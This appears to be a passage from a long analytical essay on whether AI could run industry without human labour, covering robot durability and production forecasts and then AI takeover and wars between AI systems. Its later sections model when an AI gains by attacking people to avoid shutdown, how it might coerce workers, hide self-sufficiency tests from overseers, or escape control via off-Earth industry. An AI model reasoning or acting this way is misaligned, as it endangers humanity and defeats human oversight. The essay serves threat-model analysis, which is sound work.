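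### Whether repair would keep up with decay

The robots are the weakest part of the plan. Factories worldwide have more than four million industrial robots, but nearly all are arms bolted to the floor. Manufacturers shipped only somewhat more than 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Few robots of any kind could replace an inverter or rebuild another robot's wrist without help.

The number of working robots would grow only if they repaired and built robots faster than robots broke down. Suppose a settlement starts with 100 working robots, and faults disable 40% of them each year. The remaining robots spend part of their time repairing the broken ones and building new ones from scrap.

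| Repaired or built each year, per 100 working robots | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 161 | 259 | 673 |

A modest difference in the repair rate determines whether the settlement dies out or grows nearly sevenfold. Nobody knows the breakdown rate or the repair rate for robots working without human help. Manufacturers know how often their machines break down, but human technicians repair those machines, using a supply of new parts.

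The rates would also change over time. A robot made from car parts would probably be weaker and less precise than the one that built it, and after a few generations the robots might be too clumsy to build another. Repairs would take longer as the robots emptied the nearest buildings of good bearings, motors and sensors. But the AI would learn from every failure and could redesign its robots around the parts that were easiest to find. The first few years would probably be the most dangerous, when the AI had the least experience and the fewest robots.

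The robots would also have to learn the skills of the people they replaced. Under the salvage objection, they would have time to do so, which is reasonable as long as the settlement is stable or growing. If it shrinks by 10% a year, it loses half its robots in under seven years, and with them the ability to practice.

If everyone died at once, that would be close to the worst case for the machines. The asymmetry claim concerns farmland, water and air that fail over years or decades, while technicians are still alive to install the right inverters, stock the warehouses and train the robots. A settlement founded during such a decline could start with hundreds of tested robots instead of two, and with a much better idea of how often they break.

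## Whether robots could do the remaining work, and when

Most of the work that people still do in mines, chip plants and power systems is repair. Purpose-built machines can't do much of it, because the sites vary, parts can need delicate handling and faults are often unexpected. The question is therefore how soon general-purpose robots could do this work.

Those robots improved very quickly in the autumn of 2026. But they still fail at many ordinary household chores, and their makers have published little about how long the robots last.

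### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind's newest robot model can already do a simple factory job. Parada (2026) announced it on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. A second model tracked the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

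Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and its performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is encouraging for automating thousands of different jobs, because a few weeks of training for each would be manageable.

But Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. If the robot got 48 of 50 brackets right, for example, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. Without the line's speed, outsiders can't tell how many workers the robot would replace.

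An error rate of 4% also matters more in repair than in sorting, because a repair is a long sequence of steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time will finish a 20-step repair only 44% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more try at that step, it will finish about 97% of the time. A second try works for a dropped bracket, but it won't help with a stripped thread or a bolt lost inside a vacuum pump.

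### Pianos, dishes and light bulbs

General-purpose language models can now also control robots, although they were trained mainly on text, images and code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

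OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at walking to a goal, which all the models could do, and at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack. None of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

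The conveyor result, a perfect score after five practice attempts, is impressive and the most relevant to industry. But a conveyor brings the part to the robot, while repair usually requires going to the machine and finding out what is wrong with it. The robot itself also never needed repair in the simulation.

Real robots show similar unevenness. The table below combines results for Gemini Robotics 2.5 from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) with results for its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2, its first model that could control a humanoid's whole body, in July.

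| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 2.5 | 93% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 2 | 92% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweep litter into a dustpan with a brush | 2.5 | 52% |
| Pick something up from the floor | 2 | 46% |
| Tie a trash bag | 2 | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 2 | 36% |

The robot could nearly always take the light bulb out but usually failed to put one in, presumably because it had to line up the threads first. These results are discouraging for robotic repair, because mechanics have to put machines back together as well as take them apart.

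These figures may soon be out of date. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which real two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model closed the toolbox and swept up the litter, which the previous model had never done. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

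Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks progress across several such tests. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, each within minutes and for about $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially when a couple of new models account for much of the gain. If each task took ten minutes, $12 a task would come to $72 an hour, far more than most mechanics earn.

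None of these results involves diagnosing a broken machine or shows how many months a robot can work before breaking down. Rapid improvement on household tests therefore does not show whether robots could keep a mine running for a year.

### How fast factories could make them

Capable robots would also have to exist in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they warn against relying on that trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

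Most of a humanoid's parts would be easy to get. Factories already make about 7 billion cameras a year. The scarce part is the precision gear reducer, which sits between a motor and a joint. It lowers the motor's speed and raises its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, as well as smaller reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought these reducers.

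Better hands could lower that limit. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If other manufacturers did the same, each robot might need three or more times as many reducers. But making reducers does not require a cleanroom, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think anything above 15 million would take unusually good luck.

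Those are annual rates at the end of 2030, so they don't show how many robots would be at work by then. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would make about 4.5 to 7.5 million robots over those three years. The slow start in 2028 would reduce that total.

In its early years, a robot boom would increase the number of people that machine industry depends on, because people would build the robot factories and, at first, run them. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff. They note that Agility Robotics plans a higher density of workers at its humanoid factory in Oregon, with 500 people in 70,000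 square feet. At that density, the 20 plants would employ nearly 800,000 people, though larger plants should need fewer people per square foot. These figures exclude the people who make reducers, motors and batteries.

### Replacing 30 million workers

Suppose machine industry needs 30 million workers, which is within the range of the earlier rough count. A robot working three shifts a day could replace three of them, so 10 million robots would be enough. If each robot lasted two years, factories would have to make 5 million a year to keep the number steady.

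The two-year life is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Average service life | Replacements needed each year | Compared with Epoch AI's scenario for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 million | More than even the lucky case |
| 1 year | 10 million | Top of the plausible range |
| 2 years | 5 million | Bottom of the plausible range |
| 5 years | 2 million | Clearly achievable |
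| 10 years | 1 million | Easily achievable |

Doubling how long robots last would halve the number of replacements, as would halving the number of robots needed. So a company that makes robots more durable might do as much to make machine industry independent of human labor as one that opens several new factories.

The 10 million figure may be too high, because the 30 million workers include people who feed, house and treat the others, and robots need none of that. Removing those workers leaves about 12 million, whom 4 million robots could replace by working three shifts each. But the figure may also be too low, because robots are still slow. If each job took them three times as long as it takes people, replacing the 12 million workers would take 12 million robots. Scattered work raises the number further, because a robot waiting at a remote substation can't also work shifts in a mine.

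Making robots takes labor too. Forethought puts the price of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and uses $100,000 in its calculations. It also suggests that labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If half the $100,000 paid for labor at $40,000 a year, each robot would take about 1.25 worker-years to make, including the work at its suppliers. A robot that replaced three workers for two years would do six worker-years of work, about a fifth of which would be needed to make its replacement. If it lasted less than five months, it would do less work than it took to make, and an industry that depended on such robots could not sustain itself.

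Human workers might remain longest where wages are low. At the same price per robot, replacing 5 million robots a year would cost $500 billion, or about $17,000 a year for each of the 30 million jobs, before electricity and repairs. That is less than an American mechanic earns but more than manual workers earn in much of the world. Companies would have little reason to buy robots for a mine in a poor country until robot prices fell, even if its ore was important to everyone else.

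### Robots building robots

Robots that could do every physical job could also build more robots. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that their number would at first double about once a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought's page gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, which must be a mistake, since manufacturing accounts for about a tenth of an economy of about $26 trillion that year. The mistake does not affect the estimate, which uses only the ratio.

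Forethought then adjusts the doubling time from two years to about a year or less. Doubling would be slower after accounting for the time needed to build large factories, often more than a year, and for the wages of the people who build things, which the calculation leaves out. But automated factories could run day and night, which should more than make up for the wages, and better management by AI might make everything two to four times as productive.

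This probably underestimates the time a self-sufficient machine industry would need. Manufacturers buy their electricity, ore and transport from other industries. Doubling those industries too would take longer, because power stations and railways need much more capital than factories do for each dollar of yearly output. Also, much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and other products whose factories can't easily switch to making robots.

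The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to buy another $100,000 robot every five months. But that price is for robots made in existing factories. Doubling the number of robots would also require new factories, and building them in a few months would be enormously expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

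Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method, which values a robot's work at today's wages, even though wages would fall as robots became common. Forethought also gives two final figures for the doubling time: about a year in the main text, and "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

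Neither method allows for robots wearing out. Suppose 100 new robots each build one robot a year:

| Robots working | If they never wear out | If they last two years | If they last one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| After 2 years | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| After 3 years | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| After 5 years | 3,200 | 1,300 | 100 |

With a two-year life, the number still grows by about 62% a year, doubling roughly every 17 months, but with a one-year life it doesn't grow.

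Robots would probably become easier to make as factories gained experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and its figure for the whole economy is three. Going from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 10 million would take just over nine doublings. That would take about nine years at one doubling a year, or between five and six if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings. In Epoch AI's scenario, factories run by people could reach 10 million sooner. Robots building robots would matter more once there were millions of them.

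### Ten years or fifty

In their debate, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back mainly by their brains. Lee thinks their bodies hold them back at least as much, especially their hands, because the human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors can't record the signals a robot would need to learn human touch. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lasers to make up for seeing less well than people do.

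Events in the autumn of 2026 favored Cotra on this point. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was remarkably good. A newer model also more than doubled the success rate on XDOF's tasks in two months, so software must have caused much of the earlier failure. Better software may not be enough for every job, though. Finding the start of a thread inside a pump may require much more sense of touch than painting a picture does.

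Robots might be able to do the work even with poor hands. Lee himself suggests that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs so that cheap, reliable robots could operate them. This would work better for new equipment than for existing mines, substations and chip plants, which are what the machines would be left with if people disappeared.

Durability is the stronger part of Lee's case. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee says nobody would find a robot worth using if its elbow motor failed every week and the whole robot had to go back to the factory. An AI could keep a thousand such robots running by constantly repairing and replacing them, but not tens of millions.

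Better software can't solve this problem as quickly as it raised the test scores. An AI might design a tougher elbow in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it, and robots would have to use it for a long time before anyone knew whether it lasted. Engineers can speed up durability tests by running parts hotter or harder than normal, but a motor that passes may still fail from causes the test didn't reproduce, such as fine quartz dust getting past the seal.

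Lee also doubts that robots will take over the last 1% of the work. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long 99.99% would take. In the meantime, a company can hire people for whatever the robots can't do. If each of 10 million robots needed a person's help 1% of the time, 100,000 people would have to be on duty at any moment, which means employing about 400,000. That assumes each person can move instantly from one robot to the next. Scattered sites would need many more people, who would spend most of their time waiting.

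This is a good reason to expect people to remain in the supply chain for years after robots do nearly everything, but a weaker reason to expect them to remain for fifty years. Cotra replies that an AI could learn to handle surprises in general, much as language models learned many different mental tasks at around the same time. A model that could work out unfamiliar faults would not need separate training for each one, although it would still have to recover the tacit knowledge behind some jobs.

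Lee is cautious because he was too optimistic about another company's robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held it back, since the technology already worked. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a fully capable prototype to get 100 million to a billion humanoids working.

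Epoch AI's scenario suggests that this is too slow for the number of robots needed here. If demand surged, factories might make 10 million humanoids within three or four years, and machine industry may not need 100 million. Producing enough robots therefore seems unlikely to take most of Lee's fifty years. His forecast depends on durability and the last 1%. Putting the chance that robots can do the remaining work within twenty years below 10% requires great confidence that at least one of those problems will remain unsolved until the mid-2040s. That seems too confident after the progress of 2026. Cotra's ten years seems possible but short, because demand would have to surge soon, and that would leave only a few years to show that the robots could maintain each other.

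### A route without robots

Cotra also leaves open a route that avoids humanoids. Very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory research that leads to the microscopic, self-copying machines she has imagined, which might be partly biological. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

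Forethought treats such machines as the last stage of industrial growth and uses animals as a guide to how fast they might multiply. Under good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can respond to their surroundings in more complex ways than bacteria can. These examples show that such copying speeds are physically possible, but not that anyone could build a machine that copies itself as fast as a fruit fly and also makes computer chips, or how long that would take.

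Most of the arguments about hands and elbow motors would not apply to machines of this kind. They might bring back some direct dependence on nature, though, if they needed clean water or a narrow range of temperatures. In that case, the pollution that killed people could also harm the machines.

### What faster AI research would change

In November 2026, forecasts of when AI will automate AI research moved sharply earlier. In an update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

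If they are right, robots' brains could improve very quickly. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots, so research that improves language models could improve robots too. Better AI could also design reducers, plan factories and write the software for testing them. Such progress would make the surge in demand that Epoch AI imagined for the end of 2027 considerably more likely than it seemed in April.

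But the same forecasts are much less informative about when the supply chain could run without people. Forethought gives several reasons to expect physical work to be automated later. Research on AI happens entirely on computers and leaves a record in code and documents, while data about physical work is expensive to collect. A company that trains a capable AI can run millions of copies almost at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots. Robot technology also improves more slowly. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI software doubles every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes between one and four years to double.

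Faster AI research could increase dependence on people for a while. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before it replaces them, because directing them requires only better software and some cameras. An AI company in 2028 might have superhuman AI researchers and still be hiring every electrician it could find.

### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra wants to see graphs of how robotic hands improve and how many humanoid robots are made each year. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also check whether robots were taking over tasks at companies such as TSMC.

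As an early indicator, Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and particularly what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but factories still made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would remain essential. A rapid rise in humanoid numbers, even with mediocre hands, would persuade him that he had been wrong.

Robotics was clearly advancing in late 2026. Humanoid output was growing fast from a tiny base, and Samsung had announced a plan to put maintenance robots into chip plants from 2028. But neither robot hands nor prices had improved enough to settle the argument. The most useful missing figures are how many hours a humanoid works between repairs in an ordinary factory, and how much of each repair another robot can do. A manufacturer that reported thousands of hours between repairs, with robots doing nearly all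 the repair work, would give Cotra better evidence than another rise in the test scores.

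## What the dependence changes in a war between AI systems

Suppose two AI systems control rival groups of companies or countries, and each could win a war in a way that also ruined the world's farmland. The winner's own industry would eventually stop if it still needed human workers, but could carry on if it didn't.

A six-month war could end before damage to the biosphere stopped the industry of the side that caused it, because stored food would keep workers alive for months or longer and some machines would run for a while without them. The dependence wouldn't save the losing side, but it would make victory much less valuable to the winner.

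### Killing everyone today

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A post from AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, since an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself.

AI Impacts adds that good robot hands would not be enough for an AI that had never practiced the dead workers' skills, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

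An AI could first test whether it can make semiconductors or run its own grid, but the post argues that people would probably notice, because an AI doing either is much easier to spot than one that lies about its goals. This argument looks weaker in late 2026, because Samsung and SK hynix want autonomous chip plants by 2030. Companies may pay for the tests themselves and see nothing suspicious in them.

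The AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it could replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the workers live all over the world and may have very different beliefs. This is a good objection while industry needs tens of millions of people. But an AI that had quietly gained control of a power company might not need to persuade the staff of anything, as long as it kept paying them and their families were safe.

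Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. The post replies that the usual argument that an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power. But the post concedes that an AI might do something similar to murder-suicide, which some humans commit.

Readers of the LessWrong post *a tai which kills all humans might also doom itself* suggested ways an AI could avoid this outcome. It might find a simpler way to make chips, build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn repairs, or keep some humans working for several generations. One commenter complained that the post ignored obvious fixes and made no effort to think "from the AI's perspective". One reader argued that an AI able to kill everybody at once would already have made itself independent of humans.

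That last point doesn't follow, because wrecking an industry takes much less skill than running one. Another reader described how an AI might be able to do only the wrecking, in a scenario more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. A fairly weak AI seizes data centers and power supplies without thinking through the consequences, and when it later needs maintenance, no technicians are available.

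The other suggestions are reasonable, but most of them take time. The dependence therefore gives a competent AI a reason to delay killing people, but perhaps not a reason to spare them permanently.

### When an attack would still pay

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to compare holding back with attacking. An AI earns a reward *r* in every period it runs. If it holds back, people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. If it attacks, it loses *C* in reward once, always wins, and then runs forever. It values a reward in the next period at *γ* times the same reward now.

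- Value of holding back = *r* ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))
- Value of attacking = *γr* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*

The attacker in this model never needs human workers. If its machines instead stop *T* periods after the attack for lack of workers, the first term in the value of attacking is multiplied by (1 − *γ^T*). With monthly periods and *γ* = 0.99, running a year from now is worth about 11% less than running today. Suppose also that the attack costs nothing.

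| Choice | Value, in months of running |
|---|---|
| Hold back, with a 1% chance of shutdown each month | 50 |
| Hold back, with a 5% chance of shutdown each month | 17 |
| Attack, and the machines stop after 2 years | 21 |
| Attack, and the machines stop after 10 years | 69 |
| Attack, and the machines never stop | 99 |

At a 1% monthly risk, or about 11% a year, holding back is worth more than twice as much as attacking and then running for two more years. The dependence restrains this AI even though the attack is free and certain to succeed.

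At a 5% monthly risk of being eliminated, the AI does better by attacking, because it would probably not have lasted long anyway. In a war, that risk could come from a rival AI instead of from people. The losing side would then have the least reason to spare the workers both sides need.

The AI's beliefs about salvage matter as much as the facts. If it thought salvaged chips and robots would keep it running for ten years, it would attack even at a 1% risk, whether or not salvage really worked.

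The dependence would matter less to an impatient AI. If *γ* were 0.9, losing its industry after two years would reduce the value of victory by only 8%, compared with 79% for the patient AI. It might still hold back, because impatience also makes lasting security less valuable, but its need for workers would hardly affect the decision.

### Overdrawing a shared reserve

Much environmental damage in a war would be gradual, such as a polluted river or a burned forest. Each side would get the full military benefit of the damage it caused, but would bear only part of the harm to the workers and farms they shared. The two sides might therefore cause more damage than either could withstand.

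Language models have made this kind of mistake in experiments. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that refilled fastest when half full. They told each copy to keep its own electricity service going as long as possible, and warned that heavy use could reduce later supply for everyone. The copies could not communicate or see how much the others had taken.

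When the reserve could refill as fast as the copies needed, the GPT, Gemini and Grok models all maintained it. When the copies' combined need was 20% above the fastest refill rate, their requests averaged 1.21 times that rate over the first 12 of 24 rounds, and the reserve fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7.

They could have avoided this by demanding less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would have depleted it, much as the models did.

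This is direct evidence that a shared need does not guarantee restraint, even among agents told to protect their own future. But the GPT and Gemini models were small, cheap versions, and running the reserve down was not fatal because the ordinary grid covered any shortage. More capable models might plan further ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim, an earlier set of shared-resource simulations, to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

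Communication may help AI systems survive, though perhaps least when resources are scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them. This raised the survival rate of whole groups by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed every agent. AI systems at war over shrinking supplies of land and water would be closer to the second case.

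### Deadlines and accidents

An AI that understood its supply chain perfectly might still fail to limit the damage from a war. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The simulation scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's peak score was typically 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole increase.

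Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action to represent an accident or an unauthorized act. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Two of the three all-out attacks happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had already chosen severe steps scored at 725 and 950. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any, even when they were losing.

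These models are now several generations old, and their survival in the game did not depend on human workers. The deadline result still fits the arithmetic above, in which an AI that expects to lose soon has little reason to protect its long-term supplies. The accidents are a different problem, because needing workers can influence what an AI chooses but can't prevent damage that nobody chose. In Critch's production web, no single planner decides whether to cause the damage.

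### Whom the restraint protects

By the earlier rough count, today's machines may depend on only about 1% of humanity, if industries can shrink to the part that serves computing. An AI that knew exactly what it needed might feed the towns around its mines and chip plants while billions of other people starved. As automation reduced the number further, the AI might need only the small group of coerced workers or willing defectors that Cotra described in her debate with Lee.

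Dependence on human labor does not prevent a takeover that keeps the workers alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI without robots could still rule the world by enslaving people. Such an AI would need to protect some farms, but not to let the farmers make any important decisions.

In a war, the dependence could put workers in more danger. If an industry can't run without its engineers, a rival can stop it by killing them or driving them away. Shared suppliers reduce this incentive. If both sides bought lithography machines from ASML, neither would gain much from the loss of its staff in the Netherlands, although the side with more spare parts might still benefit because it could keep its machines running longer.

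### When one side no longer needs people

If one AI system becomes self-sufficient before its rival, the restraint applies only to the rival. Ruined farmland would eventually stop the rival's industry but not the first system's. The asymmetry claim would then be true only of the first system.

The side whose industry does not need human workers would still have to survive until its rival's industry stopped. If the rival's machines could run for two years without workers, that side would face two years of war against an opponent with nothing left to protect. Its own industry could keep running after the farms failed, but could still be destroyed directly.

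An AI system might do better to wait before attacking its rival. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, a side that started out equal to its rival would be twice as large after one year and eight times as large after three, if the rival did not grow. But the rival would know this too, and might attack before it fell behind.

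Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists between an AI and a human authority if each knows the other's incentives and the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because the humans have reason to shut it down first. The proof does not cover several AI systems, but the same reasoning seems to apply. In the example above, self-sufficiency raises the value of attacking from 21 months to 99, while holding back is still worth 50. A rival that expected this change would have reason to fight before the other system became self-sufficient.

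*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also identifies the building period as the most dangerous time for the AI. In its scenario, an AI takes over one country and builds its robots there. Other countries could attack before the robots were ready, and rival AI systems would have time to take over countries of their own. The post's guess of about a year to build the robots looks much too short, since Epoch AI's scenario takes about three years to reach millions of humanoids a year, even with suppliers from the whole world.

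However, the first side to free itself from human labor might not keep its lead for long. Rival mines and chip plants often buy from the same manufacturers, so the other side could soon buy the same robots. A war or an export ban would stop those sales and lengthen the lead.

### Moving industry off Earth

Potapov thinks an AI could use space to escape human control without fighting. The AI would cooperate with people while it built an industry off Earth, perhaps on Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful metals. At first it would still import precision parts from Earth, so a war there would cut off its supplies. As it made more of those parts itself, people would lose the ability to shut it down.

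Saklakov's formulas support this idea. If the risk of shutdown fell to zero, holding back would be worth 100 months in the example and attacking would be worth 99, so the AI would gain nothing by attacking, even if the attack itself caused it no losses.

Potapov acknowledges that people might not be able to promise credibly to keep cooperating, and that the AI might not be able to prove it would never turn on them. He argues that an independent AI would have less reason to attack because it would no longer need Earth's resources or fear human control, though he does not claim that this would make it friendly.

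The argument is less reassuring when there are two AI systems. A rival that stayed on Earth could also build spacecraft and either attack the industry on Mars or compete with it for materials, so the AI on Mars would still face some risk. That AI would have little to lose from a war that ruined Earth's farmland, while its rival might still need people who depended on that land for food.

Space industry would probably also arrive too late to prevent the first dangerous period. Potapov suggests that such a project could take several decades to a century. If Cotra's forecast for 2036 is right, rival AI systems would stop needing human workers long before any of them could operate without Earth.

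### Before, during and after the transition

As long as machine industry needs millions of workers, deliberately killing everyone would be self-defeating. The greater dangers are a takeover that keeps the workers alive and a war that gets out of control. Such a war could kill most of humanity and destroy the machines as well.

During the confusing transition that Cotra predicts in *Planned Obsolescence*, an AI might not know whether it still needed people. AI Impacts would presumably expect a careful AI to wait until it was sure, but by the numbers above, it might not. Attacking is worth 99 months of running if the AI is self-sufficient and 21 if it still needs people, while holding back is worth 50. The AI would therefore do better to attack once it was about 37% sure that it was self-sufficient. If it lost the equivalent of 20 months of running in the war, it would need to be about 63%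 sure, which still leaves a large chance of destroying itself along with everyone else.

One side is most likely to start a war on purpose during the transition away from human labor. The side that is ahead may overestimate its independence, and the side that is behind may think it has to act soon. Both would also have more robots to fight with than before.

Once every side is self-sufficient, human extinction becomes a greater danger, because the machines could continue without people. Ordinary industrial growth could cause extinction even without a war, by destroying the biosphere. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that even an AI that cared very slightly about humans might keep them alive, because doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. The AI might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. The post's rough guess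 is that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

That guess may be too hopeful if several AI systems are at war. Redwood Research lists a few cases in which caring slightly about people would not be enough, including impatience, mistakes, and an industrial race in which sparing people would take a large share of any one AI's resources. It also notes that having many rogue AI systems makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths.

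Self-sufficient AI systems could still deter each other by threatening each other's power stations and chip plants. That might prevent a war between them, but it would give neither side a reason to protect farmland.
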